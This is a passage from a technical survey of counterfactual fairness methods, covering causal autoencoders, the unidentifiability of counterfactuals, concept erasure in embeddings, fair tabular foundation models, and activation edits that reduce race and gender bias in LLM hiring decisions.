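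In simulations with known equations, VACA was much more accurate than a method that trains a separate network for each variable, where errors can build up along a path. On a simulated version of the German credit data, VACA's mean squared error for counterfactual features was 0.10, against 0.41 for that method. A third method, which uses invertible networks, had an error of 0.11. On a simulated version of Adult, the invertible networks were more accurate than VACA, with an error of 0.01 against 0.05.

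Sanchez-Martin and colleagues studied fairness on the real German credit data, with sex as the protected attribute. They trained support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, on four sets of inputs. Unfairness is the average change in the predicted probability of being a good risk when an applicant's sex changes. The F1 score combines the share of predicted good risks that are actually good with the share of actual good risks that are correctly classified.

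| Inputs | F1 score | Unfairness (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 71.7 | 14.0 |
| All features except sex | 69.5 | 13.3 |
| Only features that sex does not affect | 59.5 | 0.14 |
| VACA's codes, without the one for sex | 70.8 | 0.51 |

VACA's codes appear to remove nearly all the unfairness with almost no loss in performance. But VACA also generated the counterfactuals for the test, so the result mainly shows that its encoder and decoder are consistent with each other. Changing sex cannot affect the third classifier's inputs, yet its unfairness isn't exactly zero, presumably because the decoder reproduces those inputs imperfectly.

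A classifier that approves everyone would have an F1 score of about 82, because 700 of the 1,000 people in the data are good risks. All four classifiers in the study score lower, partly because their training gave equal weight to good and bad risks. The study therefore shows that the codes predict about as well as the full record, but it doesn't show that either predicts well.

### Combining both versions of a person

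A predictor that uses only U discards every feature that A affects. The representation of Zuo and colleagues keeps them by combining U with the average of a person's actual and counterfactual features. Any symmetric function s, one whose result does not depend on the order of its inputs, can take the place of the average:

R = [ s(x, x′), u ].

An applicant with X = 5 in group 1 and X = 3 in group 0 gets an average of 4 whichever group she actually belongs to. One alternative is to use the larger of the two values.

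For the proof, write the distribution of R after setting A to a′ as an average over the possible values of U:

P( R_{A←a′} = r | x, a ) = Σ_u P( R_{A←a′}(u) = r ) · P( u | x, a ).

For a fixed u, the causal model determines the person's features in every group. Setting A to a′ changes which version is the actual one, but the symmetric function's output does not depend on this, so the first factor is the same for every a′. The second factor is the distribution of U given the real record, which also does not depend on a′. R therefore has the same distribution for every a′, and so does any prediction from R.

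The proof also shows a limit on what the method can add. If U determines both versions of a person, it also determines their average, so a flexible enough predictor could learn everything in R from U alone. The average helps a simple predictor that cannot compute a complicated function of U.

A simulation shows this advantage. In it, X depends on the sine and cosine of two hidden variables, Y depends on X, and every predictor is linear:

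| Predictor | Mean squared error | Average change when A changes |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.017 | 1.250 |
| Augmentation | 0.347 | 0.537 |
| Penalty | 0.860 | 0.257 |
| U only | 0.787 | 0 |
| U and the average | 0.474 | 0 |

Adding the average reduced the error by 40% with no loss of fairness. But the researchers calculated the counterfactual features from their own equations and the true hidden variables, U, so the perfect fairness score applies only when U is already known. No encoder could recover all of U from a group 0 record, because the second hidden variable has no effect on X in that group.

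Another problem is that a decoder rarely reproduces real features exactly. Suppose the encoder gives our applicant u = 2 instead of 3, and the decoder computes X as 2A + u. For group 1 the decoder gives X = 4, but her actual X is 5. Her generated counterfactual in group 0 has X = 2, so her average is (5 + 2)/2 = 3.5. If we start from the counterfactual record, with X = 2 and the same u, the decoder returns 4 for group 1 and the average is 3. Her representation has changed by half of the decoder's error. That error is also the only information the average adds to u, so on real data adding this information weakens the guarantee.

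The table gives the Adult results for two causal graphs, one with a single U and one with Kim and colleagues' separate variables. The change is the average difference between a person's actual and counterfactual predictions.

| Predictor | Accuracy, single U | Change | Accuracy, separate U₁ and U₂ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 81.4% | 0.234 | 81.7% | 0.229 |
| Augmentation | 79.5% | 0.172 | 80.5% | 0.185 |
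| Penalty | 78.8% | 0.087 | 79.1% | 0.082 |
| U and unaffected features | 76.0% | taken as 0 | 78.6% | taken as 0 |
| Zuo and colleagues | 79.5% | 0.013 | 79.3% | 0.016 |

The new representation was more accurate than the penalty and changed much less with A. Augmentation removed only about a fifth to a quarter of the unfairness. With a single U, the predictor that avoids all descendants of A was barely more accurate than guessing that everyone has a low income, which was right 75.2% of the time in Moyer and colleagues' version of the data.

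Autoencoders generated all the counterfactuals for these tests, but not every method used the same one. Zuo and colleagues removed the outcome from the autoencoder only for the last two rows, because those predictors need the autoencoder for new people, whose outcomes are unknown. The rows may therefore measure changes against different counterfactuals. The new method's advantage over the penalty also disappeared on the law school data with separate hidden variables, where the average change was 0.108 for the new method and 0.099 for the penalty.

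The same approach works when only some effects of A are unfair. Suppose a lender considers the effect of sex on education acceptable but its effect on occupation unfair. The representation keeps the applicant's actual education and averages her occupation with the one she would have had as a man with the same education. Zuo and colleagues tested this on Adult with a single U, treating the effect on education as acceptable. The average change fell from 0.188 without a fairness constraint to 0.013, while accuracy fell from 81.4% to 79.5%.

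## Can anyone know what a person would have been like in another group?

Every test of counterfactual fairness relies on a claim about what a person's record would have been in another group. It may be impossible to find out which of these claims are true, and some critics think that "the same person with a different race" does not describe anything.

### Two models, the same data

Suppose X = A + ε, where the group A is 0 or 1 and the error ε is −1 or 1 with equal probability. In one version, each person has a single error that would be the same in either group. In the other, X = A + ε_A, and each person has two unrelated errors, one for each group. The table shows how common each kind of person is.

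| X in group 0 | X in group 1 | Shared error | Separate errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| −1 | 2 | 0% | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 25% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 25% |

In both versions, half of group 0 has X = −1 and half has X = 1, while half of group 1 has X = 0 and half has X = 2, so the data would look the same. But the predictor X − A is counterfactually fair only if the error is shared. If the errors are separate, changing A changes the prediction for half of the population.

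Silva calls this kind of difference "undetectable by experiment", as with the unknown correlation in his earlier example. Infinitely many other mixtures of the four kinds of people would also fit the data. Kusner and colleagues accept this and describe the untestable parts of a causal model as conjectures that researchers should revise if new data contradict them. The statistician Philip Dawid goes further and calls such assumptions metaphysical, though Silva says even Dawid accepts that some questions need counterfactuals.

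Silva recommends more work on calculating the range of answers that the data allow. In this example the range is useless, because the share of people whose prediction changes could be anything from 0% to 100%.

### Many hidden variables fit the same records

Autoencoders have a further problem when a record contains several features. Suppose U₁ and U₂ are independent standard normal variables, and one decoder generates

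X = (U₁, U₂) in group 0 and X = (U₁ + 2, U₂) in group 1.

A second decoder does the same in group 0 but generates X = (U₂ + 2, −U₁) in group 1. This rotates the hidden variables by 90 degrees, which does not change their joint distribution, so both decoders fit the data perfectly, as would a decoder that used any other angle. But for a person in group 0 with X = (1, 0), the first decoder gives (3, 0) as her record in group 1, and the second gives (2, −1).

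Rotating the hidden variables by the same angle in both groups would not change the counterfactuals, because the encoder would reverse the rotation before the decoder applied it again. The counterfactuals change only if the angle differs between groups. A network that uses the same weights for both groups may tend to learn similar angles, but that tendency comes from the network and isn't evidence about people.

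*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025) argues that generative models cannot support causal claims without proof that the data and the stated assumptions allow only one answer. It includes VACA, the autoencoder built around a causal graph, among the methods that lack such a proof.

### Fairness under several rival models

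If nobody can tell which model is right, researchers could train a predictor to be roughly fair under all the plausible ones, as Russell, Kusner and colleagues proposed in *When Worlds Collide*. They relax the criterion so that a prediction may change slightly when A changes, and they penalise larger changes under each model that experts have listed.

Suppose one expert thinks that belonging to group 1 (A = 1) raises a test score X by 2 points, and another thinks it raises the score by 1. The predictor X − 2A is fair under the first model, but under the second, changing A changes the prediction by 1. With the predictor X − 1.5A, the change is 0.5 under both. No linear predictor that uses the score is exactly fair under both models, so the tolerance for such changes has to be above zero.

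This approach assumes that one of the listed models is close to the truth. If the real effect were 4 points, changing A would change X − 1.5A by 2.5. Ball (2018), in *Fairness in Machine Learning with Causal Reasoning*, extended the idea to representations. He trained an autoencoder with an adversary to produce a single short code that is fair under several causal graphs at once, and tested it on simulated data.

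### Unmeasured common causes

A model may also leave out something important. Family income, for example, might raise both a student's grades and her entrance exam score. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, measured how unfair a predictor could become as a result. They assume that the causal graph is otherwise right and that each feature is a function of its causes plus a normally distributed error. A hidden common cause then appears as a correlation p between the errors of two features. Their method has four steps:

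1. Fit the model as if p were zero, and train a predictor on the estimated errors.
2. Fit the model again with another value of p, and use it to generate each person's counterfactual record.
3. Estimate the errors in the counterfactual record with the first model, make a new prediction, and average the squared change over everyone.
4. Repeat this for every p up to the largest value that experts find plausible.

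On the law school data, with race as the protected attribute, unfairness rose quickly as p moved away from zero, then slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then quickly again. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that the first jump came from a slightly wrong model and the last from numerical problems. Two ordinary regressions, one with race and one without, had higher unfairness scores at every p. But their scores are not directly comparable with the fair predictor's, because each was the average squared distance between the regression's predictions and the fair predictor's on the real records. A regression could therefore score badly just by using more information.

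A simple calculation suggests that this kind of hidden cause does little harm. Suppose that

GPA = 2A + ε₁ and LSAT = A + GPA + ε₂,

where both errors have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.5. A regression that ignores the correlation estimates LSAT = 1.5 · GPA, with no direct effect of A. Both coefficients are wrong. Now take a student in group 1 whose errors are both 1. Her GPA is 3 and her LSAT is 5, so the estimated LSAT error is 5 − 4.5 = 0.5. In group 0 her GPA would have been 1 and her LSAT 2, and the estimated error would have been 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 again. The estimated GPA error is 1 in both cases. A predictor that uses only these estimates is therefore still counterfactually fair.

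The two mistakes cancel because the hidden cause is unrelated to A. They also cancel with nonlinear equations if the regression is flexible enough, so much of the unfairness that Kilbertus and colleagues measured may come from an imperfect fit.

A hidden cause that also influences A is more dangerous, and the experiments do not include one. In the earlier income example, upbringing accounted for 6 of the 7 points between the groups. An analyst who did not know this would subtract all 7 points from the incomes of group 1, so changing a person's group would change her score by 6 points.

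### An unknown causal graph

Researchers are often unsure which arrows belong in a causal graph. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ graphs, far too many for experts to compare by hand. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* uses an algorithm to search for graphs consistent with the data. The user first rules out impossible arrows, such as one from income to age, then runs the algorithm on many random resamples of the data and fits a causal model to every graph it finds. Finally, the user calculates how many of a classifier's decisions would change under each model if the protected attribute A changed.

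The simulation has a protected attribute, A, and two features. The audited model is a logistic regression that did not use A. The table shows the share of people with a negative prediction who would have had a positive one if A had been 1 instead of 0.

| Assumption about the graph | Average share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 0% to 60% |
| No feature affects A | 58% | 50% to 67% |
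| A does not affect the first feature | 0.4% | 0% to 7% |

The last two audits contradict each other, although both have fairly narrow intervals. A narrow interval shows only that the graphs satisfying the user's assumption give similar results, not that the assumption is true.

The researchers also audited classifiers that predict reoffending from the COMPAS data without using race. They assumed that no other feature affects race, age or sex, and that these three do not affect one another. Under these assumptions, if the Caucasian defendants whom the logistic regression labelled low risk had been African American, it would have changed its prediction for 26.5% of them (interval 24.5% to 29.1%). For another classifier, the figure was 28.8%, and the interval had no visible width.

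These intervals leave out a good deal of uncertainty. The method assumes no hidden common causes, and it fitted linear equations in which each person keeps the same error in both groups. As in the first example, no data can confirm that the error is the same.

### Assuming that people keep their place

A stronger assumption can reduce the possible counterfactuals to one. In an example by De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, X is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in group 0 and between 1 and 2 in group 1. A person in group 0 has X = 0.8. If X = A + U, she would have had 1.8 in group 1. But the data fit equally well if X is U in group 0 and 2 − U in group 1, and then she would have had 1.2. The first model keeps her ahead of 80% of her group, while the second puts her ahead of only 20%. If we assume people keep their rank, 1.8 is the only possible answer.

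With several features, there is no obvious way to rank people. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues instead require an optimal transport map to produce each group's features from the hidden variables. They fix the distribution of the hidden variables in advance, and under some technical conditions each group has exactly one such map. To find a person's counterfactual features, we follow her own group's map backwards from her features to her hidden variables, and then the other group's map forwards.

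The basic result requires continuous features, as many hidden variables as features, and hidden variables that are independent of A. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues also cover some cases with unmeasured common causes, if the data include suitable extra variables. However, the answer is unique only because of choices that the data do not determine. With several features, choosing a different distribution for the hidden variables can produce different counterparts, as can using the direct transport between groups that De Lara and colleagues studied.

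One test of the method used ellipses, where the right answers are known. An angle stands for A, the ellipse's two radii are the hidden variables, and the record is a single point on the ellipse. From this point, the model has to find the points at all other angles. Its average error was 0.8%, compared with 2.3% for a similar model without optimal transport and 607% for an earlier method.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues generated chest X-rays with the patient's race changed. A classifier's AUC for recognising race differed by 0.05 points between the generated and real images, compared with 8.6 points for an earlier method. The generated images therefore look like those of the other group. This doesn't establish that they show what the same patient's chest would have looked like, and the researchers warn against treating such scores as evidence of causal validity.

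They consider it important for fairness that changing groups does not reverse the order of two people. But discrimination may have already reversed that order, as in the earlier example of two people who scored 70 and 72 on a test. A method that assumes people keep their rank cannot detect this.

### Can we change only a person's race?

Even if we knew the right equations, "setting A" might not have a clear meaning. The legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann raised this problem in a 2018 law review article, *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination*, where she objected to defining discrimination as the effect of changing a person's race while everything else stays the same.

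Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, direct the objection at causal graphs. These graphs assume modularity, meaning we can change one causal link without affecting the others. Suppose a graph has an arrow from being Catholic to attending Sunday Mass. If modularity holds, we could make all Catholics attend a synagogue on Saturdays instead without changing what "Catholic" means or any of its other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this is a conceptual mistake, because Mass is part of what makes Catholicism what it is, a relation they call constitutive rather than causal. Similarly, we cannot study how water behaves without one of its hydrogen atoms, because what remains is no longer water.

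They apply this to the Berkeley admissions data. The usual graph has one arrow from sex to choice of department and another from sex to admission. But they argue that part of what sex means in our society is that people see mathematics as a male subject. If so, we cannot hold the choice of department fixed, switch the applicant's sex and call the result the effect of sex alone.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that individuals can differ from their group's norm, like a Catholic who never goes to Mass. Their objection is about what a social category means across a whole society. They propose diagrams that show what makes up such a category, so that people can debate which ways of acting on its meaning are wrong.

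The objection affects path-specific fairness more than ordinary counterfactual fairness. Path-specific fairness depends heavily on modularity because it has to change some effects of A while holding others fixed, whereas ordinary counterfactual fairness lets all the effects change together. But ordinary counterfactual fairness still needs background variables that belong to the person and not to her group. If schooling and other people's expectations are part of what race is, researchers may disagree about what those variables contain.

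Kusner and colleagues reply that it is counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat an intervention on race as shorthand for many specific interventions, each of which may be possible, though nobody could carry them all out together. For example, researchers have changed the names on job applications to study how employers respond to an applicant's perceived race.

This reply works well when the question is how a decision-maker reacts to a name, but it is less convincing for the law school model, where changing a student's race also changes their grades and test scores. Changing race could stand for different schools, different parents or different treatment by teachers, and each could lead to different scores. Researchers who use the shorthand should therefore say which interventions it stands for. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would also dispute the name example, since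 they think most interpretations of such experiments make the same mistake.

Silva calls the objection an "old favorite zombie". As he describes it, critics argue that no aspect of race can be a cause because race has many parts and no single intervention clearly controls them all. He is right that this conclusion does not follow. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue instead that the supposed effects of race and sex are partly what race and sex consist of, and they say explicitly that the difficulty of the intervention is not the problem. Silva does not answer this point, and he leaves the debate to other authors.

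### Changing the circumstances instead

In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) use backtracking counterfactuals, which leave every equation in the causal model unchanged. They keep a person's race fixed and ask what other background circumstances would have led to a different decision, rather than what would have happened if her race had been different.

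Suppose an employer hires everyone in the majority group, but hires people in the minority group only if their qualification score is above zero. Scores have a standard normal distribution in both groups. To find a person's opportunities, we draw new scores for her at random, apply the employer's rule, and keep the draws in which she gets the job. For someone in the majority, we keep every draw, so the average score is 0. Someone in the minority has fewer ways to get the job, since we keep only her positive draws, and their average is about 0.8.

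Bynum and colleagues turn this into a criterion called individual equality of counterfactual opportunity:

P(S* | Ŷ* = y*, Ŷ = y, x, a) = P(S* | Ŷ* = y*) for every outcome y*.

S is the set of circumstances that count as a person's opportunities, and asterisks mark counterfactual values. The circumstances that lead to a given decision must have the same distribution for this person as for the whole population or, alternatively, for another group. A related measure, effort, is the distance between a person's actual circumstances and those that would have changed the decision.

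The experiment tested the criterion on 5,000 students from the law school data, with race reduced to majority or minority and first-year grades to high or low. It compared each student with the other racial group. The four predictors were a random one, a full one using all the features, one that left out race and sex, and the counterfactually fair one, which uses only residuals.

The result depended on the choice of S. If S contains only the background variables behind a student's GPA and LSAT score, the random and counterfactually fair predictors meet the criterion because the model makes those variables independent of race. When Bynum and colleagues added the LSAT score itself, none of the four predictors met it. Even random decisions failed, because no predictor can change the difference in LSAT scores between the groups.

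They conclude that, in such a case, we must either change whatever produced the gap in scores or decide that the gap is morally acceptable and leave the scores out of S. The criterion can therefore reveal faults in society as well as in a predictor. This also makes it a poor guide for a law school choosing among the four predictors, since all of them fail it.

Backtracking also leaves the problem of knowledge unsolved. Bynum and colleagues still had to infer each student's background variables from an assumed causal model, using the same kind of linear equations as Kusner and colleagues. They also had to decide which circumstances a person could change and how likely each change was, and no dataset contains those answers either.

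## Do these methods work inside large pretrained models?

A large pretrained model has already learned to represent people before anyone tries to make those representations fair. When a language model reads a biography, it turns the text into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Few users can afford to retrain such a model with a fairness penalty, so most can only edit the embedding. The same embedding may also serve many tasks. There is often no column for A to delete or adjust, and a first name, a pronoun or a college can reveal A. Researchers need examples labelled with A to work out the edit, but they can then apply it to people whose A they do not know.

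### Removing a direction

The simplest edit treats embeddings as points in space and removes the direction that separates the groups. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, train a linear classifier to predict A. Its weights form a vector w, and they remove the part of each embedding that lies along w:

x′ = x − ( w · x / ‖w‖² ) · w

A new linear classifier can often still predict A from another direction, so they repeat both steps, a method called iterative nullspace projection. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that one projection, along the difference between the groups' averages, hides gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds do. It also changes the rest of the space less.

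Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a linear probe trained with a convex loss, such as the one in logistic regression, can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the groups have the same average embedding. By Jensen's inequality, the probe's average loss is at least as high as it would be if each person's embedding were replaced by their group's average. If those averages are equal, the probe would then give everyone the same output, so it can't beat a constant guess.

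Their method, LEACE, makes the averages equal while moving the embeddings as little as possible. For two groups, the formula is

x′ = x − [ δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ ] · δ,

where δ is the difference between the group averages, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings.

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on embeddings of short biographies from the language model BERT, where the task was to predict a person's profession and A was gender. After the edit, logistic regression could not predict gender better than guessing. Accuracy on professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 19.8 to 8.4 percentage points, but rose again to 15.8 points when they refitted the classifier to the edited embeddings. Users who train their own classifiers could therefore lose most of the improvement.

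### What a linear probe misses

Suppose an embedding has two numbers and the groups are equally large. Half of group 0 is at (0, 1) and half at (0, −1), while everyone in group 1 is at (2, 0). The group averages are (0, 0) and (2, 0), so the first number separates the groups. LEACE sets that number to the overall average of 1 for everyone. Group 0 is then at (1, 1) and (1, −1), and group 1 is at (1, 0).

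Every linear score now has the same average in both groups, and logistic regression gives everyone a 50% chance of belonging to group 1. But a probe that squares the second number identifies everyone's group correctly.

Linear erasure guarantees neither independence nor demographic parity, because some linear rules can still discriminate afterward. For example, a lender that approves everyone whose second number is above 0.5 approves half of group 0 and nobody in group 1. Training a probe for A with a convex loss would not produce this rule, but a lender could arrive at it while predicting something else.

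Belrose and colleagues doubt that any method can hide A from every nonlinear probe without destroying useful information, unless it uses detailed knowledge of how the data were generated. In the worst case, an embedding could contain A in encrypted form.

### Equal averages within each outcome

Making the groups' overall averages equal can also create differences among people with the same outcome. Suppose a linear score averages 1 for people who would repay a loan and 0 for people who would not, regardless of group. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other would repay, the group averages are 0.6 and 0.4. An eraser that makes these equal must either destroy the score's information about repayment or introduce a difference between the groups among people with the same outcome. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that this conflict arises whenever the outcome and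 the attribute are associated. It is a version, for averages, of the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds.

One study treated hiding an attribute as a privacy problem, using 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. After LEACE, a probe could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis.

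He and colleagues therefore adapted LEACE to equalise the averages within each diagnosis instead. This recovered most of the lost accuracy for linear classifiers, and the leak within each diagnosis stayed close to the level with LEACE. The new version is designed to leave an overall difference between the groups, so it suits equalized odds better than demographic parity.

### Splitting an existing embedding

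Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRSPLIT*, divide the coordinates of an embedding into a Fair Space, which the classifier uses, and a Sensitive Space, which it never receives. For each coordinate j, they measure how much it varies among people with the same outcome, V_y, and among people in the same group, V_a. They then calculate

b_j = V_a / (V_y + V_a)

and assign the coordinate to the Fair Space if b_j, averaged over recent batches of data, is above 0.5. A coordinate with V_y = 2 and V_a = 6 scores 0.75, so it stays. Training also reduces the dependence between the Fair Space and A, measured by the HSIC, and increases it in the Sensitive Space.

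They proved that the gap between the groups' average scores is at most a constant times

√( (size of the Fair Space) × HSIC ).

The proof covers linear classifiers and uses a simple form of the HSIC that is zero whenever the groups have equal averages. The guarantee therefore has the same weakness as linear erasure. Shkabrii and colleagues report that a nonlinear probe can still recover A from the Fair Space.

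They tested whether a Fair Space can be reused, using photographs of celebrities and three image models whose weights they left unchanged. They trained a small network on top of each model to predict high cheekbones, with gender as the protected attribute. They then trained a new linear classifier on the resulting Fair Space to predict age, without using gender labels. The parity gap fell from 21.4 to 9.1 points for one version of CLIP, from 23.4 to 12.2 for another, and from 23.5 to 9.1 for DINOv2. Average precision, a measure of how well a classifier ranks people, stayed within 5% of the ordinary classifier's.

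These results show smaller measured gaps but not independence, and they involve no causal model. The method also depends on good labels for A, which are hard to get when someone has to guess A from a name or face. In a separate test on celebrity photographs, the parity gap was 52.8 points without the method and 18.3 with it. With the method, the gap rose to 28.0 when 30% of the gender labels were missing, and the improvement disappeared when 30% were wrong.

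### Nonlinear erasure

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, apply the design of the fair autoencoder to embeddings from language models. For an embedding x with the code z, training minimises

(error in rebuilding x) + λ · HSIC(z, A).

On BERT embeddings of biographies, a probe predicted gender from the codes with about 56% accuracy, which is close to guessing. Another probe predicted professions with about 74% accuracy, compared with 56% and 61% for two versions of the strongest earlier method at a similar level of leakage. On LLaMA embeddings, probes predicted professions from the codes with about 81% accuracy and gender with about 63%, so more information about gender remained than with BERT.

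Simai and colleagues proved that the codes keep everything except A if the rebuilding is perfect, the codes are exactly independent of A, and x comes from A and a hidden variable U that is independent of A. The last condition is false for these biographies because U would have to include a person's profession, and many professions have far more men than women.

The decoder can also produce an embedding for the other group from the same code. According to the theory, this embedding is correct only if no rearrangement of the values of U leaves its distribution unchanged. A discrete U meets this condition if all its values have different probabilities. A continuous U never does, because we can always reverse people's ranks, similar to how the earlier encoder flipped the sign of the code in one group.

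*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) acknowledges that infinitely many pairings of embeddings are consistent with perfect erasure. It addresses this by assuming that changing the attribute moves an embedding mainly along the line between the group averages. This assumption concerns the geometry of embeddings, not how a person's life would have differed, so neither method can establish counterfactual fairness.

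### A pretrained model for tables

Tabular foundation models are pretrained to make predictions from tables. A user gives the model some rows with known outcomes, and it predicts the outcomes of new rows without further training. The user therefore has no training step in which to add a fairness penalty. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* adds one during pretraining instead.

FairTFM is trained on artificial tables. Each training step picks a random column to serve as the protected attribute A and trains the model to predict both the outcome and A for new rows. A gradient reversal layer turns the predictor of A into an adversary by reversing its training signal before it reaches the shared network. A user later marks the protected column in the example rows, and the model does not need A for new people.

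The researchers tested FairTFM on 120 tasks from American census data, covering five outcomes, three protected attributes and eight states. Compared with the strongest ordinary model of this kind, it reduced three measures of group unfairness by 32% to 75% and lost 2% to 11% of the accuracy. At the strongest fairness setting, a probe predicted A from the embeddings of Alabama income data with an AUC of 0.542, compared with 0.783 from the raw features and 0.5 for guessing. The embeddings were therefore close to independent of A, at least as measured by this probe.

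The paper defines a fair representation as one independent of A among people with the same outcome. But the predictor of A never receives the outcome, so training pushes the embeddings towards overall independence instead. As with the X-rays, the two aims conflict when base rates differ.

FairTFM has no causal model. An earlier model, FairPFN, was trained on artificial data generated by causal models to make counterfactually fair predictions. On the census tasks, its parity gap was only 4.3 points, but its AUC of 0.695 was the lowest of all the models compared. All three fairness measures compared groups, so the experiment does not show which model is closer to counterfactual fairness. How close FairPFN comes to counterfactual fairness depends on how well the artificial causal models match the process that generated the user's data.

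### Editing a model that screens job applicants

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models whether to interview job applicants. They used real résumés from the information technology field and changed the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

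Karvonen and Marks found almost no bias in the four open models they tested with a simple prompt. They then added details about a real employer, such as its name, location and description of its culture. For one model, Mistral Small, this raised the difference in interview rates between Black and white applicants from 2 to 11 percentage points. Three leading commercial models had differences of 6 to 9 points. Wherever a bias appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

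The models' explanations did not reveal this. Changing the name or gender reversed one commercial model's decision on 63 résumés, and none of the explanations mentioned race or gender.

To reduce the bias, Karvonen and Marks edited the open models' activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer. They took the difference between the groups' average activations, divided each coordinate by its standard deviation and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction u. The edit is

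v′ = v − ( v · u − b ) · u,

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. If those averages are 3 and 1, every activation gets the value 2 in that direction. They did this for race and for gender, at every layer and for every piece of text.

The edit reduced the differences in interview rates to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1 point. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than half a point for two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two. Encouragingly, the edit worked on real résumés even though Karvonen and Marks had calculated the directions from artificial examples. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, such as that of Emory or Morehouse, a historically Black college.

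This edit removes less than LEACE does. Dividing by the standard deviations usually turns u away from the difference between the averages, so the groups can still differ in other directions. Karvonen and Marks aimed to reduce the effect of race and gender on decisions, not to remove every trace of them from the model. They reduced the measured gaps without using a causal model of the applicants.

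### What a name swap tests

Anyone can test whether a model treats the same résumé differently under another name by running it on both versions. Counterfactual fairness concerns a different résumé, which nobody can observe, listing the schools, jobs and grades the applicant would have had in another group.

Suppose discrimination has left every member of group 1 with two fewer years of work experience, so X = U − 2A. A model that scores applicants by X and ignores names passes the swap test. But it isn't counterfactually fair, because an applicant from group 1 with 3 years of experience would have had 5 in group 0, and her score would have been 2 points higher. Scoring by X + 2A is counterfactually fair, because she gets 5 in either group. However, if the model infers A from her name, changing only the name lowers her score from 5 to 3, so the model fails the swap test.

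Swapping the name on an application tests only the direct effect of the group that the name suggests. Swapping the college tests another signal of race, but Karvonen and Marks chose the colleges to signal race, not to estimate where each applicant would have studied if their race had been different. Comparing average interview rates is an even weaker test, because individual decisions that change in opposite directions cancel out in the average.

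### Steering with generated counterfactuals

Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, tried to go beyond a bare swap. They used TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables, to predict urinary tract infections in young children and reoffending in the COMPAS data, with race as the protected attribute in both tasks.

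They created two kinds of counterfactual record. In the first, they changed only race. In the second, a language model also changed any features it judged race to affect. They discarded 32% of the generated records for the infection task and 23% for COMPAS because those records conflicted with a causal graph estimated from the data.

Next, they looked for the layer where race mattered most. Switching off the best candidate, layer 10, reduced the effect of race on predictions by only 1.6%, so the effect was not concentrated in any one layer. They then calculated a steering vector, the difference between layer 10's activations for the actual and counterfactual records, and added a multiple of it to the activations during prediction.

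The table shows results in percentage points. The effect of race is the average change in predicted probability between a person's actual and counterfactual records.

| Source of the steering vector | Infections: effect of race | Infections: accuracy | COMPAS: effect of race | COMPAS: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection data, only race changed | −15.4 | −5.5 | −8.9 | −4.3 |
| COMPAS, only race changed | −12.5 | −1.0 (not significant) | +16.5 | −2.5 (not significant) |
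| Infection data, language model | −2.1 | 0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| COMPAS, language model | −8.8 | 0 | −4.6 | −0.6 (not significant) |

The effect fell in seven of the eight cases, and vectors from one task often worked on the other. Changing only race in a record can make the record unrealistic, which may explain why vectors built from such records reduced accuracy more. But the two kinds of vector also differ in sample size and filtering, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

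Adding the same steering vector to a person's actual and counterfactual activations leaves the difference between them unchanged at that layer. Steering can therefore reduce the effect of race only if the rest of the network responds less to that difference, and the network may then respond less to useful differences too. The edit by Karvonen and Marks avoids this problem in the directions it covers, because it gives the actual and counterfactual activations the same value in those directions.

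Anderson and colleagues write that their framework needs no prior causal model. In practice, it relies instead on what the language model has implicitly learned about the effects of race, which nobody can read as a set of equations. The graph used for filtering is a limited check, because the algorithm that estimated it assumes linear effects and no hidden common causes. The steering vectors are also derived from the same kinds of generated records that are used to test fairness.

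Most of the reduction was in the direct effect of race. In several cases, the effect through other features stayed the same or rose slightly, although counterfactual fairness requires removing both effects.
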